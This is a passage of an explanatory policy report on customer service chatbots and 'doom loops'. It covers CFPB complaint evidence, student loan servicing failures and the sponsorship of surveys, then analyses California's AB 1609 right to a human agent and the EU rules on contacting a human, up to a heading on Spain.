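A risk more specific to chat is that customers get used to giving personal details in it. In May 2022, scammers posing as the delivery company DHL emailed people a link to a fake chatbot, which showed them a photo of a damaged package and asked them to pay extra shipping costs. Desperate customers may also type sensitive information into a real chat in the hope of getting help, and the company then has to protect the chat log as carefully as the account.

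There is little evidence that some groups fare worse, though the claim is probably true. The CFPB wrote that chatbots fail more often for people with limited English or limited access to technology, but it gave no rates and quoted nobody from either group. PBS's *Customer service chatbots used by banks raises concerns for consumer watchdog* reports that the agency also found older customers at risk of getting stuck in a loop. The CFPB's complaint database tags complaints from people who give their age as 62 or over, so researchers could use the published narratives to compare older and younger customers' complaints about chatbots. The database has no such tag for language or disability.

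Language models have probably reduced the disadvantage that people with limited English face in automated customer service, because they can interpret misspellings and unusual phrasing and reply in many languages. They help much less when a customer's screen reader does not work with the chat window or a voice system fails to recognise the customer's speech. The CFPB's 2023 report does not discuss disabled customers.

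### Doom loops that run through people

The CFPB later applied the term "doom loop" to a problem in which software played a much smaller part. In October 2023, 28 million Americans resumed payments on federal student loans after a long pause during the pandemic. The companies that handle the loans, called servicers, were not ready. The average caller waited 73 minutes, according to a CFPB figure that Sen. Elizabeth Warren cites in letters to servicers.

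The CFPB (2024) reports in the *Annual Report of the CFPB Student Loan Ombudsman* that, after the wait, call centre workers referred many borrowers to a web page. The page gave the phone number they had just called, or directed them to a government agency, which sent them back to the servicer. One borrower called this a "death loop to nowhere". Some borrowers tried for many hours without finding basic information about their accounts, and others could not enrol in plans that based payments on income.

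The CFPB received 18,277 student loan complaints between July 2023 and June 2024, including those about debt collection, and the ombudsman's report quotes 73 of the borrowers. Of these, 38 reported financial harm totalling more than half a million dollars, and 48 reported delays totalling 401 months. The financial harm came from every kind of servicing error, including unauthorised withdrawals and wrongly reinstated balances, so the total does not measure what doom loops cost. The CFPB's summary of the report gives an average wait of eight months for a solution, which matches 401 months divided among the 48 borrowers who reported a delay. The average across all 73 would be five and a half months. Neither average describes a typical borrower, because the ombudsman chose these cases to illustrate serious problems.

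A rough test for telling a failure of automation from a failure of staffing is whether hiring more people, and changing nothing else, would have helped. It would have shortened the student loan queues, although the new staff would also have needed the authority to fix an account. It would not have helped the person with the debt collection notice, because the software offered no way to reach the extra staff. Bilt's case involved both failures, since its customers could not get past the chatbot and some then waited days in a queue for a representative.

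The two failures also need different remedies. A right to ask for a person would have helped in the debt collection case, but it would have done little for student loan borrowers, who were already waiting to speak to a person and often reached one. A limit on waiting times or a duty to resolve the problem would have helped them more.

The boundary between chatbots and phone menus is not always clear, because companies often put one automated system behind another. Consumer Reports covered both in a memo to the CFPB, which was then planning a rule against doom loops at financial companies. In the debt collection complaint, neither the chatbot nor the phone menu led to a person.

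### The research behind New York's proposal

In October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) proposed a rule on automated customer service. The department cited new research by Protect Borrowers and Columbia Law School's Center for Law and the Economy, according to Protect Borrowers' *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026).

Protect Borrowers is an advocacy group that investigates financial companies, sues them and campaigns for stricter rules, so it has a stake in what the research finds. It is also close to the people who produced the earlier federal evidence. Its head, Mike Pierce, is a former CFPB official. Erie Meyer, who described the complaints in 2023, has since become a senior fellow at the Columbia center, according to an author list in Nguyen, Kaplan and colleagues. The research may still be right, and former officials know the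 complaint records unusually well, but DCWP's citation should not count as independent confirmation of what the CFPB reported.

Protect Borrowers' *Bilt 2.0 Supervision Letter and Customer Complaint Catalog*, published in March 2026, collects more than 75 public reviews by Bilt customers, which the group found and evaluated with AI tools. The reviews describe missed rent payments, late fees and anger at the company's automated agents. Because the group searched for bad experiences, which some customers of any large company will have, the collection cannot show what share of Bilt's customers had trouble. It is more useful for identifying what went wrong, because the same few problems recur in accounts by people who presumably did not know one another.

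Senator Warren's letter takes its description of the chatbot from Protect Borrowers' letter to the CFPB, so her letter and the advocacy group's press release count as a single source for that claim. The complaints to the CFPB that ProPublica quotes are better corroboration because customers sent them directly to the agency.

Collections like this will matter more now that the CFPB has decided to stop publishing complaint narratives (Berry, August 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*). Reporters and advocates will still collect customers' stories, but they will choose which ones to publish, whereas the CFPB published them in its database whether or not they supported anyone's case.

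When DCWP's commissioner, Samuel Levine, announced the proposal, he argued more broadly that companies had long hidden behind technology to ignore complaints and avoid refunds, and said the city worried that AI would make this worse (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). The student loan case only partly supports his claim about past conduct, since much of that runaround came from people. Bilt is one piece of evidence for his prediction about AI.

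### Who pays for the surveys

Complaints do not show what customers in general experience. Surveys seem to, but most of the figures in circulation come from companies that sell to customer service departments.

The CFPB's 2023 report cites a survey in which 80 percent of people who used a chatbot came away more frustrated and 78 percent needed a human afterwards because the chatbot had failed. Its footnote cites only a Forbes article, but Inman traced the 78 percent figure to UJET, a contact-centre software vendor that the report does not name. The figure is also hard to believe as a general failure rate, since it would mean that chatbots fail nearly four times out of five, even on questions about a balance or a branch's opening hours.

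Entrepreneur reports on a survey by Qualtrics, which sells software for measuring customer experience. Nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit from it, four times the rate for AI in general. This implies that about four in five saw some benefit, although the article's headline is that people "hate" service chatbots. Glance, which sells technology for guiding customers through a company's website, surveyed more than 600 Americans and found that frustration was rising even as answers came faster, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Customer service AI bots not ready for prime time, survey suggests*. Glance recommends that companies adopt AI with human support, which is close to what it sells.

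The surveys' sponsors all gain if companies worry that a plain chatbot is not good enough, so the agreement among their findings is weaker evidence than it seems. Gartner found that most customers want companies to keep a human option, but respondents could agree without giving anything up. Asking how long they would wait, or how much more they would pay, to speak to a person would better show how much they value that option.

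Customers' preferences are also a weak sign of harm. Taobao's customers, for instance, disliked automated chats that seemed to solve their problems about as well as people did. Conversely, a customer who receives a confident wrong answer may rate the chat highly and discover the mistake a month later.

### Faster answers to simple questions

*Banking industry pushes back on CFPB's warning over use of AI chatbots* records that the industry objected to the CFPB's 2023 report when it appeared. The general case for automated agents is that they settle simple questions immediately and at any hour, which leaves human agents free for harder ones. The CFPB's report accepts part of this, acknowledging that chatbots are always available, respond immediately and may be useful for basic inquiries. Rohit Chopra, the CFPB's director at the time, directed his criticism at "poorly deployed" chatbots. PBS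 likewise notes that customers with a routine question may save minutes or hours on hold.

Companies usually support the claim with figures on use. By October 2022, nearly 32 million Bank of America customers had used its assistant, Erica, in more than a billion interactions. These figures show that people are willing to use Erica, at least for tasks such as checking a balance, but not that it solved their problems. A customer who has to ask the same question three times presumably adds more interactions to the total than one who gets an answer the first time.

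The best evidence that customers benefit is again the Taobao experiment, in which the automated agent finished standard cases much faster than people did. Repeat contact did not increase, so the time saved did not come from leaving problems unsolved. The result strongly supports the industry's claim about speed, but only for simple problems on one company's platform. The claim about availability needs little testing, because a customer who notices at three in the morning that her card is missing is better off with software that can freeze it than with a phone line that opens at eight.

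Critics of chatbots also tend to compare them with a competent person who answers promptly, but the student loan servicers could not offer that. An accurate automated answer would have served a borrower who only wanted to know when the next payment was due much better than a 73-minute wait. If enough borrowers had used automated answers, everyone else would have waited less.

That second benefit depends on what the company does with the time it saves. Customers with complicated problems gain as well if the company keeps its staff and gives them the difficult cases, but if it cuts staff in proportion to the time saved, those customers wait as long as before and have to get past the software first. The actual and planned layoffs in Gartner's survey suggest that some companies will cut staff. The CFPB argued that companies are especially likely to keep the savings where customers cannot easily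 leave, as with mortgage servicers and credit bureaus. The customer with the frozen credit report could not have taken the problem elsewhere, because only the bureau that held the report could correct it.

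## The right to a human agent on request in American law

American law gives most customers no right to speak to a person. President Biden said in 2024 that people should not have to go through "a maze of menu options and automated recordings", but federal efforts to change this had failed by June 2026, according to *Customer service chatbots* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a state bill. Governor Gavin Newsom signed that bill, AB 1609 (the Right to Human Customer Service Act), on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

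The California law requires a company only to make a "good faith effort" either to provide a human agent within 15 minutes or to offer an appointment within one business day. Headlines such as PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) overstate the requirement.

### What a right to a human has to settle

A legislature creating a right to a human agent has to decide which companies must provide one, which customers are entitled to one, and what a customer must do to request one. It also has to set how soon the agent must answer, at what hours and through which channel, and what the agent must be able to do. A gap in any of these rules can make the others less effective. For example, a five-minute limit on waiting does little for a customer who cannot find out how to ask for an agent, or who reaches one with no power to help.

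Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur introduced AB 1609 in January 2026, promising a live representative within five minutes (Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, 2026). That version only stated the legislature's intent. The first draft with working rules came in March, and it differs greatly from Chapter 733, the text that became law.

| What the law must settle | March 2026 draft | Law as signed |
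|---|---|---|
| Which companies | Revenue over $500 million and a customer service chatbot | Revenue over $500 million, with or without a chatbot, minus several exemptions |
| Which customers | No definition | People with a California account address who need help with goods or paid services |
| What triggers it | A request, or any phone call that a chatbot answers | A request |
| How soon | 5 minutes | Good faith effort at 15 minutes or an appointment within one business day |
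| Later waits | 5 minutes at a time, 10 in total | Good faith effort at 15 minutes at a time, one hour in total |
| Hours | 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. every day | The company's usual customer service hours |
| Channel | Online companies must offer a phone line | Channels the company already offers, with no 15-minute limit for email, web forms or voicemail |
| What the human agent must be able to do | Not specified | Not specified |

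### Who owes the right, and to whom

The $500 million threshold applies to gross annual revenue across the United States. A national retailer above it must therefore give Californian customers a human agent on request, even if it has few customers in the state. Companies below the threshold are exempt, regardless of how well their chatbots work.

The requirement applies even if the company has no chatbot. CalChamber (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce, complained on behalf of a coalition of trade groups that the June draft had dropped the chatbot condition, apparently by mistake, and so "vastly expanded" the bill. Legislators never restored the condition. This is good for customers, because many of the complaints the CFPB quoted in 2023 were about phone menus and keyword systems that would hardly fit the law's definition of a chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like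 responses".

The law has large exemptions. Hospitals are exempt for nearly everything a patient might contact them about, including appointments and bills. Telephone and water companies are exempt for services that comply with the state utilities commission's own rules. Electricity and gas companies have no such exemption, but the law excuses any company that cannot comply because of an emergency, a power shutoff or a computer outage, which is when customers are most likely to need a person.

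Consumer reporting agencies, which include the credit bureaus, are exempt without any conditions. This exemption entered the bill on 25 June and stayed in it. Credit reporting accounted for 88 percent of the complaints the CFPB received in 2025. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explained only that the bill exempts a number of businesses that are "otherwise regulated".

That reason is weak for the credit bureaus. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the nationwide bureaus to give people who obtain their file a toll-free number where staff are available during normal business hours, but it sets no limit on the wait. The 88 percent is little evidence of how many people want to speak to a bureau, but those who do, like the mortgage applicant with the apparently frozen report, cannot take their business elsewhere.

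The law's definition of a customer also leaves gaps. It covers people who live in California, as determined by their account address. CalChamber had asked for this address rule so that companies would not have to work out where each caller was. But some people who need help have no account. On a strict reading, AB 1609 would not have helped the person with the debt collection notice, who had bought nothing from the collector. The California Association of Collectors opposed the bill, though, so debt collectors presumably expected it to apply to them.

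Software companies worried instead that the law's exemption for business customers was too narrow. It covers only phone and chat lines that serve no one but other businesses, and the Business Software Alliance (2026) pointed out that an office worker who asks for help through a shared support page would fall outside it. The legislature made no change. The drafting is clumsy, but at worst it gives some business customers a right they did not need.

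### What happens after the customer asks

A covered company must provide a "simple" way to ask for a human agent on every channel where it serves customers. This is the firmest part of the right because the good faith standard does not weaken it. Until August the bill also required the feature to be "clear and conspicuous". The legislature then dropped those words and added that a company complies if customers can ask through "commonly understood commands, prompts, menu selections, or verbal requests". A chatbot with no visible button would therefore seem to comply as long as it responds when someone types "agent". People who have struggled with chatbots before will try that, but others may not realise they can.

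When a customer asks for a human agent, the company may either connect her within 15 minutes or give her a specific appointment within one business day. The April draft left this choice to the customer. It also let her pick text, email or phone and required the company to estimate her wait, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. None of these provisions is in the final law. When a Senate committee announced the change in June, it wrote that either option would suffice, so a company could presumably give every customer an appointment rather than connect anyone within 15 minutes.

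A scheduled call can also fail to connect the customer with an agent. A commenter on Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026) predicted that companies would schedule a call for the next day and then claim that the customer had not picked up. The law has no rule for missed calls and does not require a second attempt.

After the customer reaches a human agent, the company must try not to keep her waiting for more than 15 minutes at a time or an hour in total. The hour includes time in "escalation queues", such as waiting for a supervisor. It is unclear whether the hour covers a single call or the whole problem. If it covers a single call, the count restarts when a customer's line drops, even if she has already waited 50 minutes.

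All these time limits depend on the good faith standard. In April the Assembly Judiciary Committee warned that "good faith" could cover a wide range of behaviour and suggested defining it. A June amendment added a loose definition, under which a company meets the standard by following "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" that are "designed and intended" to make it comply.

Suppose a bank plans its staffing so that nine in ten customers who ask for a person get one within 15 minutes, but in a bad month only six in ten do. If the plan was reasonable, the bank has probably not broken the law, even in its treatment of a customer who waited an hour. In practice, the duty is to plan seriously for quick answers. CalChamber wanted to delete "designed and intended" because courts might have to examine what a company had meant to do. But without those words, a company could more easily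 defend a plan it knew would fail.

### How five minutes became one business day

Legislators softened the bill mostly in three rounds of amendments. The 14 April amendments raised the five-minute limit to 15 minutes and the limit on total hold time from ten minutes to an hour. They also added the good faith standard, removed free services from the bill, and dropped the duty to set up a phone line. The 10 June amendments let companies offer an appointment, normally within an hour of the request, and the 25 June amendments extended that hour to one business day.

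The bill also lost most of the provisions that would have produced evidence about waiting times. The January version called for "tracking mechanisms" to check that companies complied, but these were gone by March. The March draft required a complaints process for people who could not reach a human agent, but this was dropped in April. The June version no longer gave the Attorney General the power to write detailed regulations, which could have explained what a reasonable standard was.

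Most of the business groups still opposed the bill in August despite these concessions, though these may have helped it pass the legislature. The final votes were 29 to 9 in the Senate and 58 to 18 in the Assembly.

### Three test cases

For example, a customer might ask for a human agent at 5:50 p.m. on a Friday, when the company's agents work from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., Monday to Friday. Fifteen minutes from her request would be 6:05, so the company could either keep an agent late or book a call for Monday. "Within one business day" most naturally means by 5:50 p.m. on Monday, three full days after she asked, or four if Monday is a public holiday. Under the draft of 10 June, the appointment would have had to be by 9 a.m. on Monday. Under the March draft, she would have reached someone by 5:55 on Friday.

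This matters a great deal if she is calling about a stolen card, since the law has no faster track for urgent problems. The law also gives her little help if she discovers the theft at three in the morning. It defines regular business hours as those when the company "customarily maintains customer-service functions". A chatbot that runs all night is arguably such a function, in which case the company would also owe her a human agent all night. The legislature almost certainly did not intend this. The definition also mentions ten hours a day, five days a week, or eight hours a day, seven days a week, but does not make clear whether these are minimums or examples.

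A shop sends a customer the wrong coat. She asks for a person, and one joins the chat after eight minutes. He can see her order but is not authorized to give her a refund.

The shop has probably complied. The law defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides direct service or support as an employee, contractor or representative, and it requires no particular skill or authority. Even an employee who pastes in replies written by a language model would seem to meet this definition. In June CalChamber asked the legislature to clarify whether the live representative must be able to resolve the problem, but the final text does not specify. The limits on later waiting apply if the agent transfers the customer to a refunds team, but probably not if he tells her that the team will email her next week.

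If a large company offers a music app that is free with advertisements or costs $10 a month without them, a listener on the free tier has no right to a human agent. The law covers only services that customers pay for.

A paying subscriber's right is less certain. The definition of services includes subscriptions, but it excludes "services or parts of services that offer a free option" with a chance to pay later. The subscriber keeps the right if "parts of services" means that the law excludes only the free tier, but loses it if having a free tier excludes the whole service. A court would probably prefer the first reading, since the second would let companies escape the law by adding a free version. The same wording makes the right uncertain for the bank customer with the disputed debit card payment, if her account is free and the bank also sells a premium one.

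### The case for timed access

District 9 of the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, sponsored the bill. It argued that chatbots repeat scripted replies and leave problems unsolved, and that the spread of the technology could displace workers. A wider group of unions gave the example of a patient who cannot reach a pharmacist. The law does rather little for that patient, because a pharmacy can comply either by returning her call within one business hour or by using the ordinary option of an appointment within one business day.

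The unions' argument about jobs is harder to assess, because the Assembly Appropriations Committee could not verify how many of the jobs at risk were held by Californians. The law will probably preserve some customer service jobs, but not necessarily in California, since it allows the human agent to be a contractor in any country. The unions' interest in jobs may help explain why the bill guaranteed customers a human agent rather than a solution to their problem.

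Zbur argued more broadly that technology should not "lock people out of the help they need" with housing, utilities, health care or travel. In an Ars Technica interview quoted by Slashdot, he said this was probably his most popular bill of the session. That is plausible, since the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a paper by the polling company Ipsos in which 88 percent of respondents preferred to talk to a human.

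A more useful survey, which the Senate Judiciary Committee quotes, asked 594 consumers how long they would wait for a person. Ori Faran, whose company ran the survey, described it in Forbes in 2024. It found that 81 percent would rather wait at least a minute for a person than deal with an AI assistant immediately. Of that 81 percent, only 12 percent would wait more than five minutes, and another 16 percent would wait 11 minutes or longer. If these groups are separate, fewer than a quarter of all respondents would wait more than five minutes. By this measure, 15 minutes is too long for most people, although someone whose rent payment had vanished would surely wait longer than someone imagining a routine question.

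### The case against it

CalChamber's coalition was only partly right to argue that time limits push human agents to hurry, and so to make mistakes and handle personal data carelessly. The law limits how long customers wait, not how long an agent may talk to them, so an agent can spend 40 minutes on a fraud case without breaking any rule. But managers with a queue to clear may still press agents to finish quickly, and the coalition is right that the law does nothing to prevent this. Hiring enough agents would solve the problem, but the coalition wanted to avoid that cost.

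The coalition also argued that companies need to put urgent calls first. The appointment option largely resolves this objection, because a company can deal with a stolen card at once and book a question about a delivery for tomorrow. But it could also lawfully answer the delivery question at once and make the customer with the stolen card wait until tomorrow. The legislature could have protected urgent callers by denying companies the appointment option in cases of fraud.

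Cost is the more serious objection. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, submitted testimony on the March draft, titled *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026). It argued that companies use chatbots largely to cope with swings in demand and that a five-minute limit would force them to hire more people instead. CalChamber likewise warned that companies might have to staff for peak demand at all times.

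A calculation with invented numbers shows how much each concession was worth. Suppose a company normally gets 100 requests for a human agent every hour of a ten-hour day, and each takes ten minutes to handle. In one hour, requests rise to 300.

| Rule | Agents needed during the busy hour |
|---|---|
| Connection within 5 minutes | 47 |
| Connection within 15 minutes | 40 |
| Extra requests moved to quiet slots within one business day | 20 |

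The company needs 17 agents in an ordinary hour. Tripling the time limit therefore saves it fairly little, while the appointment option removes most of the extra staffing. The objection about peak demand, which was a good one against the March draft, is therefore weak against the law as signed. But this concession is worse for customers, because in a busy hour most of them may have to wait for an appointment. Spain has also put waiting times into law, so companies there face a similar problem.

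CalChamber also asked that the right begin only when a chatbot is "unable to address the customer's concerns", but the legislature let customers decide when they need a human agent. Although software could answer many of their questions in seconds, under CalChamber's proposal the company or its software would in practice decide whether the chatbot had failed. The person with the debt collection notice was stuck because the system failed to detect that it could not help. The Taobao experiment also gives a reason not to wait for failure, since transfers that came only after customers grew frustrated went badly.

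InternetWorks, a trade group for online companies, objected that the bill required phone support and treated free apps, paid subscriptions and online marketplaces alike. By the time the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted these objections in late June, the bill no longer covered free apps or required a phone line.

The group also argued that companies would give up useful AI tools and rely on help pages and forums, because offering a chatbot would require them to provide human agents. This made sense while the bill covered only companies with chatbots. Under the final law, a large company gains nothing by removing its chatbot, because it would have the same duty if it offered a phone line or live chat. It might benefit from closing its live channels and accepting only email, since the 15-minute limit does not apply to email. A company with no phone service must still offer some way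 to connect "promptly" with a human agent, which should discourage this, but the law does not define "promptly".

The right's cost to a company also depends on how many customers use it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2025 that AI customer support was already quick and did not make mistakes. If a company's AI agent is anywhere near that good, few customers will ask for a human and the law will cost the company little. Companies whose customers have the most reason to ask for a human will pay the most.

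The Reason Foundation proposed replacing the time limits with a standard based on whether customers' problems are resolved, by a person or by software. This is a better goal in principle, because it would address the problem of agents who cannot give refunds and would not punish a company whose chatbot works. But resolution is hard to measure, whereas a customer can tell whether she has reached a person in 15 minutes without relying on the company's figures.

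The think tank's other criticism has become stronger since March. The think tank pointed out that the bill did not require companies to record their response times, so the Attorney General would have to prove delays from consumers' complaints. The final law still doesn't require these records, and it no longer includes the complaints process. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, and they can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. They will need to get waiting times from the companies themselves.

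Other critics would say that the legislature trusted companies too much. Doctorow (2026) argues in *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots* that companies generally use AI for tasks they don't care about doing well, and that most large firms do not run customer service to serve customers. This is too sweeping, given how well Taobao's automated agent handled standard problems. But if it is true of even some large companies, a standard that depends on good faith will work worst at those companies, where customers most need it.

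### Food delivery and the federal bill

California already had a narrower right to a human under AB 578, passed in 2025, which requires food delivery platforms to provide a clear and conspicuous way to contact a natural person. According to the Assembly Judiciary Committee's summary, a platform that uses an automated system must also let a customer with a concern "promptly" connect with that person to address it.

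AB 578 sets no limit in minutes, so a platform and a prosecutor could disagree about whether half an hour is prompt. In other ways it is stronger than AB 1609. The contact feature must be conspicuous, and the platform must actually connect the customer, not just make a good faith effort to do so. Customers are also entitled to a full refund if an order never arrives or the wrong one does, so the agent has a specific remedy to offer. These protections cover food delivery, so they would not help the customer with the wrong coat. AB 1609 adds to duties under other laws rather than replacing them, so the largest delivery platforms will have to follow both laws.

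Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in July 2025. The bill would require human and automated agents to tell customers where they are located and whether they are AI. Customers could then ask for a transfer to a call centre in the United States.

The bill deals mainly with the loss of American call centre jobs, and it would be a poor remedy for doom loops. It would let a customer who had reached a capable agent in Manila insist on a transfer to Ohio, but it would not by itself shorten the queue or give the American agent the power to solve the problem. The student loan borrowers stuck in queues in 2023 needed more staff with authority over their accounts, wherever those staff were. The bill had not become law by June 2026, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, two days after AB 1609 takes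 effect.

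## European rules on contact with a human

The European Union has no general equivalent of California's AB 1609. A 2024 review of consumer law by the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, showed that consumers dealing with a company's chatbot have no cross-industry right to human contact, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series*.

Consumers do have three narrower rights. An online trader must offer a way to contact it quickly and communicate with it efficiently. This duty covers most online purchases but doesn't specify that a person must answer. Someone buying a financial product online has the right to have a person help explain it, and someone affected by an important decision made by software alone can usually have a person review it. Neither of these last two covers an ordinary question about a late parcel.

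### Contacting an online trader

Article 6(1)(c) of the Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 lists the contact details that a trader must give consumers before they buy at a distance, for instance online or by phone. The original text required the trader's telephone number, fax number and email address "where available", so that consumers could contact the trader quickly and communicate with it efficiently. Member states pass national laws to carry out a directive, and Germany's law required a telephone number in every case.

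A German federation of consumer organisations sued Amazon over this. Before ordering, customers on Amazon's German site could open a contact page and choose to send an email, start a chat or have Amazon call them back. A further link led to a general helpline number. The federation argued that Amazon should have shown its phone number plainly, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, what the directive required.

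In July 2019, in case C-649/17, the Court ruled against the German rule. It said the directive did not oblige traders to set up a telephone line, a fax line or a new email address for consumers, and that an unconditional duty to do so seemed disproportionate, especially for small firms. A trader could use other channels, such as an online form that leads to a written answer or a quick call back, according to Pinsent Masons' *EU court rules on Amazon contact info obligations*. Traders that had a phone number could also steer customers towards instant messaging. If a trader sells only through a website, even a number that takes a series of clicks to find may be clear enough, according to the British law firm Wiggin.

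SCL's *Court of Justice rules on whether online platforms must offer telephone number* says the Court still requires platforms to provide some means of quick contact and efficient communication. National courts decide whether a particular channel meets that test, and the German court later ruled for Amazon.

The ruling therefore neither bans chatbots as a contact channel nor approves them. The Court looked at what a channel lets the consumer do. A chatbot that finds a missing parcel in ten seconds does well by that standard, unlike one that sends the same help page three times. It is harder to say whether a customer who exchanges messages with software is communicating with the trader at all. The Court was not asked this in 2019, when the dispute was about whether Amazon could use chat and callbacks in place of a prominent phone number.

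The Court also did not define "quickly", but a 2008 case on similar wording in the E-Commerce Directive gives a rough idea. In that case the Court accepted an online insurer's enquiry form, which the company answered within 30 to 60 minutes. It added that a customer who then lost internet access could ask for a channel that did not depend on it. An instant reply is fast enough by that measure, so a challenge to a chatbot would probably depend on whether its replies were useful.

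The Amazon ruling interpreted a text that has since changed. An amending directive, which has applied since May 2022, removed the fax number and the words "where available". Traders must now give both a telephone number and an email address. If they offer another online channel that lets consumers keep a dated written record, they must give its details too. All these channels must allow quick contact and efficient communication. The new wording is hard to reconcile with the best-known part of the ruling, that a trader need not have a phone line, but the efficiency test still applies.

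A chatbot therefore cannot be a trader's only contact channel, as Inside Privacy also concludes. But the amended article guarantees a phone number without guaranteeing that a person will answer it. A retailer could connect the number to a voice bot and have a language model answer emails. If neither could deal with a customer trying to cancel an order, she would have a strong argument that the retailer had broken the rule, because the Court tied efficient contact to consumers' ability to use their rights, above all the right to withdraw from a purchase. She would have almost no argument if the voice bot cancelled the order correctly, even if she had wanted to talk to a person.

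The directive also exempts health care and most passenger transport from this duty, so a stranded airline passenger cannot use it. It sets no limit on waiting time.

The Digital Services Act sets a clearer rule for online platforms such as marketplaces and social networks. Article 12 requires them to give users a direct and rapid way to contact them that does not rely solely on automated tools. This is much closer to a right to reach a human, but it covers only contact with the platform. A shopper with a complaint about a marketplace seller may reach a person at the platform and learn that the seller has to deal with it.

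### A person to explain a financial product

Directive (EU) 2023/2673 contains the EU's most explicit right to reach a human in customer service. It added to the Consumer Rights Directive a chapter on financial services sold at a distance, and member states had to apply it from 19 June 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023).

The right to human contact is part of a duty to explain. Before a consumer signs, the company must explain, free of charge, the product's main features and its possible effects on her, including what happens if she misses a payment. If the company uses online tools, the new Article 16d gives her the right to "request and obtain human intervention" before she signs. The European Parliament gives chatbots and automated financial advice ("robo-advice") as examples of such tools. It says the purpose is to help her understand how the contract will affect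 her finances.

The person must use the language of the information the company had to provide before the contract. If a Dutch bank describes a savings product in Dutch, it cannot send the customer to an English-only help desk. But a Polish customer who received the information in Dutch has no right to an explanation in Polish.

After the contract is made, the right continues only "in justified cases", which the article does not define. The right is meant to help people understand what they have agreed to, so a customer should have a good case if she cannot tell from the chatbot's answers whether her policy still covers her after a change of job, but not if she wants to know her balance. Most of the problems that make people want a human agent fall between these two examples, and national laws and courts will have to decide which of them qualify.

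The right may offer little to a customer who already has an account, such as the one with the disputed debit card payment. She understands her contract well enough and wants her money back. She could argue that hers is a justified case, but other EU law helps her more. A bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day after she reports it, unless it has good reason to suspect fraud.

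Laws on particular products can also override the new rules. Lexgo's *Financial services contracts concluded at a distance* notes that the directive covers all financial services except where specific legislation governs them. One such law, the new Consumer Credit Directive, has applied since 20 November 2026. It lets a borrower ask for human intervention when a lender uses automated processing to assess whether she can repay. A customer who wants to reach a person may therefore first have to work out which law covers her product.

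The right to "obtain" a person is firmer than California's good faith standard, but the directive sets no time limit.

Some press reports made the right sound much wider than it is. Wilson, in *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*, told listeners of the Irish radio station Newstalk that "shoppers" would soon have it. Connaught Telegraph's *New law gives consumers right to speak to human instead of chatbot* (2026) described a right to a human when shopping over the phone. Both are misleading because the directive limits the right to financial services. Someone buying a coat would benefit only if she also took out a loan or insurance for it. The second report's reference to the phone is also odd, since the right arises when a company uses online tools.

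The mistake probably arose because the same directive also requires traders, from June 2026, to provide an online button for withdrawing from a contract. Arthur Cox's *Distance marketing reforms finalised* notes that this requirement applies to every distance contract with a right of withdrawal, not just financial ones.

### Review of an automated decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. A company may make such a decision if it needs to for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

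When the company relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22 requires it to let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. In customer service, this is mostly a right to have a human review the decision, and it does not entitle anyone to a conversation. A reviewer who reads her objections and changes the result by email has met the requirement. The company normally has a month to respond to her request and can extend that by two months in complicated cases.

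Suppose a customer returns a €1,800 laptop and asks for a refund. The retailer's software compares her order history with patterns of return fraud and rejects the request, and no employee looks at the case. Small changes to these facts change whether European rules entitle her to contact with a human.

| What happened | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|
| Software refuses the €1,800 refund and no employee looks at the case | Probably, if losing the money affects her significantly |
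| Software refuses a €15 refund on the same grounds | Probably not, because the effect is too small |
| An employee with authority to pay examines the file and refuses | No, because a person made the decision |
| An employee approves every refusal that the software suggests | Probably, because the employee's part is a formality |
| The chatbot misstates the returns policy and she never applies | Probably not, because nobody has decided her case |
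| The chatbot keeps repeating itself and will not transfer her | No, for the same reason |

Much of this is uncertain because the threshold of significance is vague. The retailer would argue that its refusal has no legal effect, since the customer keeps any right to a refund she had and can still go to court. That argument is reasonable, and if it succeeded, she would have to show that the refusal affects her as seriously as a legal effect would. The regulation's examples of such serious effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human involvement. The comparison with a refused loan is fair if the customer needed the €1,800 for rent but hard to justify if she was wealthy, even though the software would treat her the same way in both cases.

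Having an employee make the final decision does not necessarily take a company outside Article 22 of the GDPR. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was itself a decision under Article 22 if lenders relied heavily on it when refusing people. A fraud score that a software vendor sells to shops could be treated the same way if the shops' staff nearly always follow it. The customer might then also have a claim to a review by the vendor, though she has probably never heard of it.

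Customers are also unlikely to invoke Article 22 if they do not know that software made the decision, and a refusal looks the same whether it came from software or a person. The GDPR lets them ask the company whether software made the decision and what logic it used, but they must think to ask. In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording the article so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even when a person could have made it. Customers would keep the right to human review, but companies would find it easier to automate the first decision.

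Most doom loops fall outside Article 22 because they involve no decision. In the debt collection case, for example, the software never recorded the dispute, so there was no rejection to review. A company that wants to avoid reviews therefore benefits from a chatbot that never reaches a decision.

### Spain's three minutes

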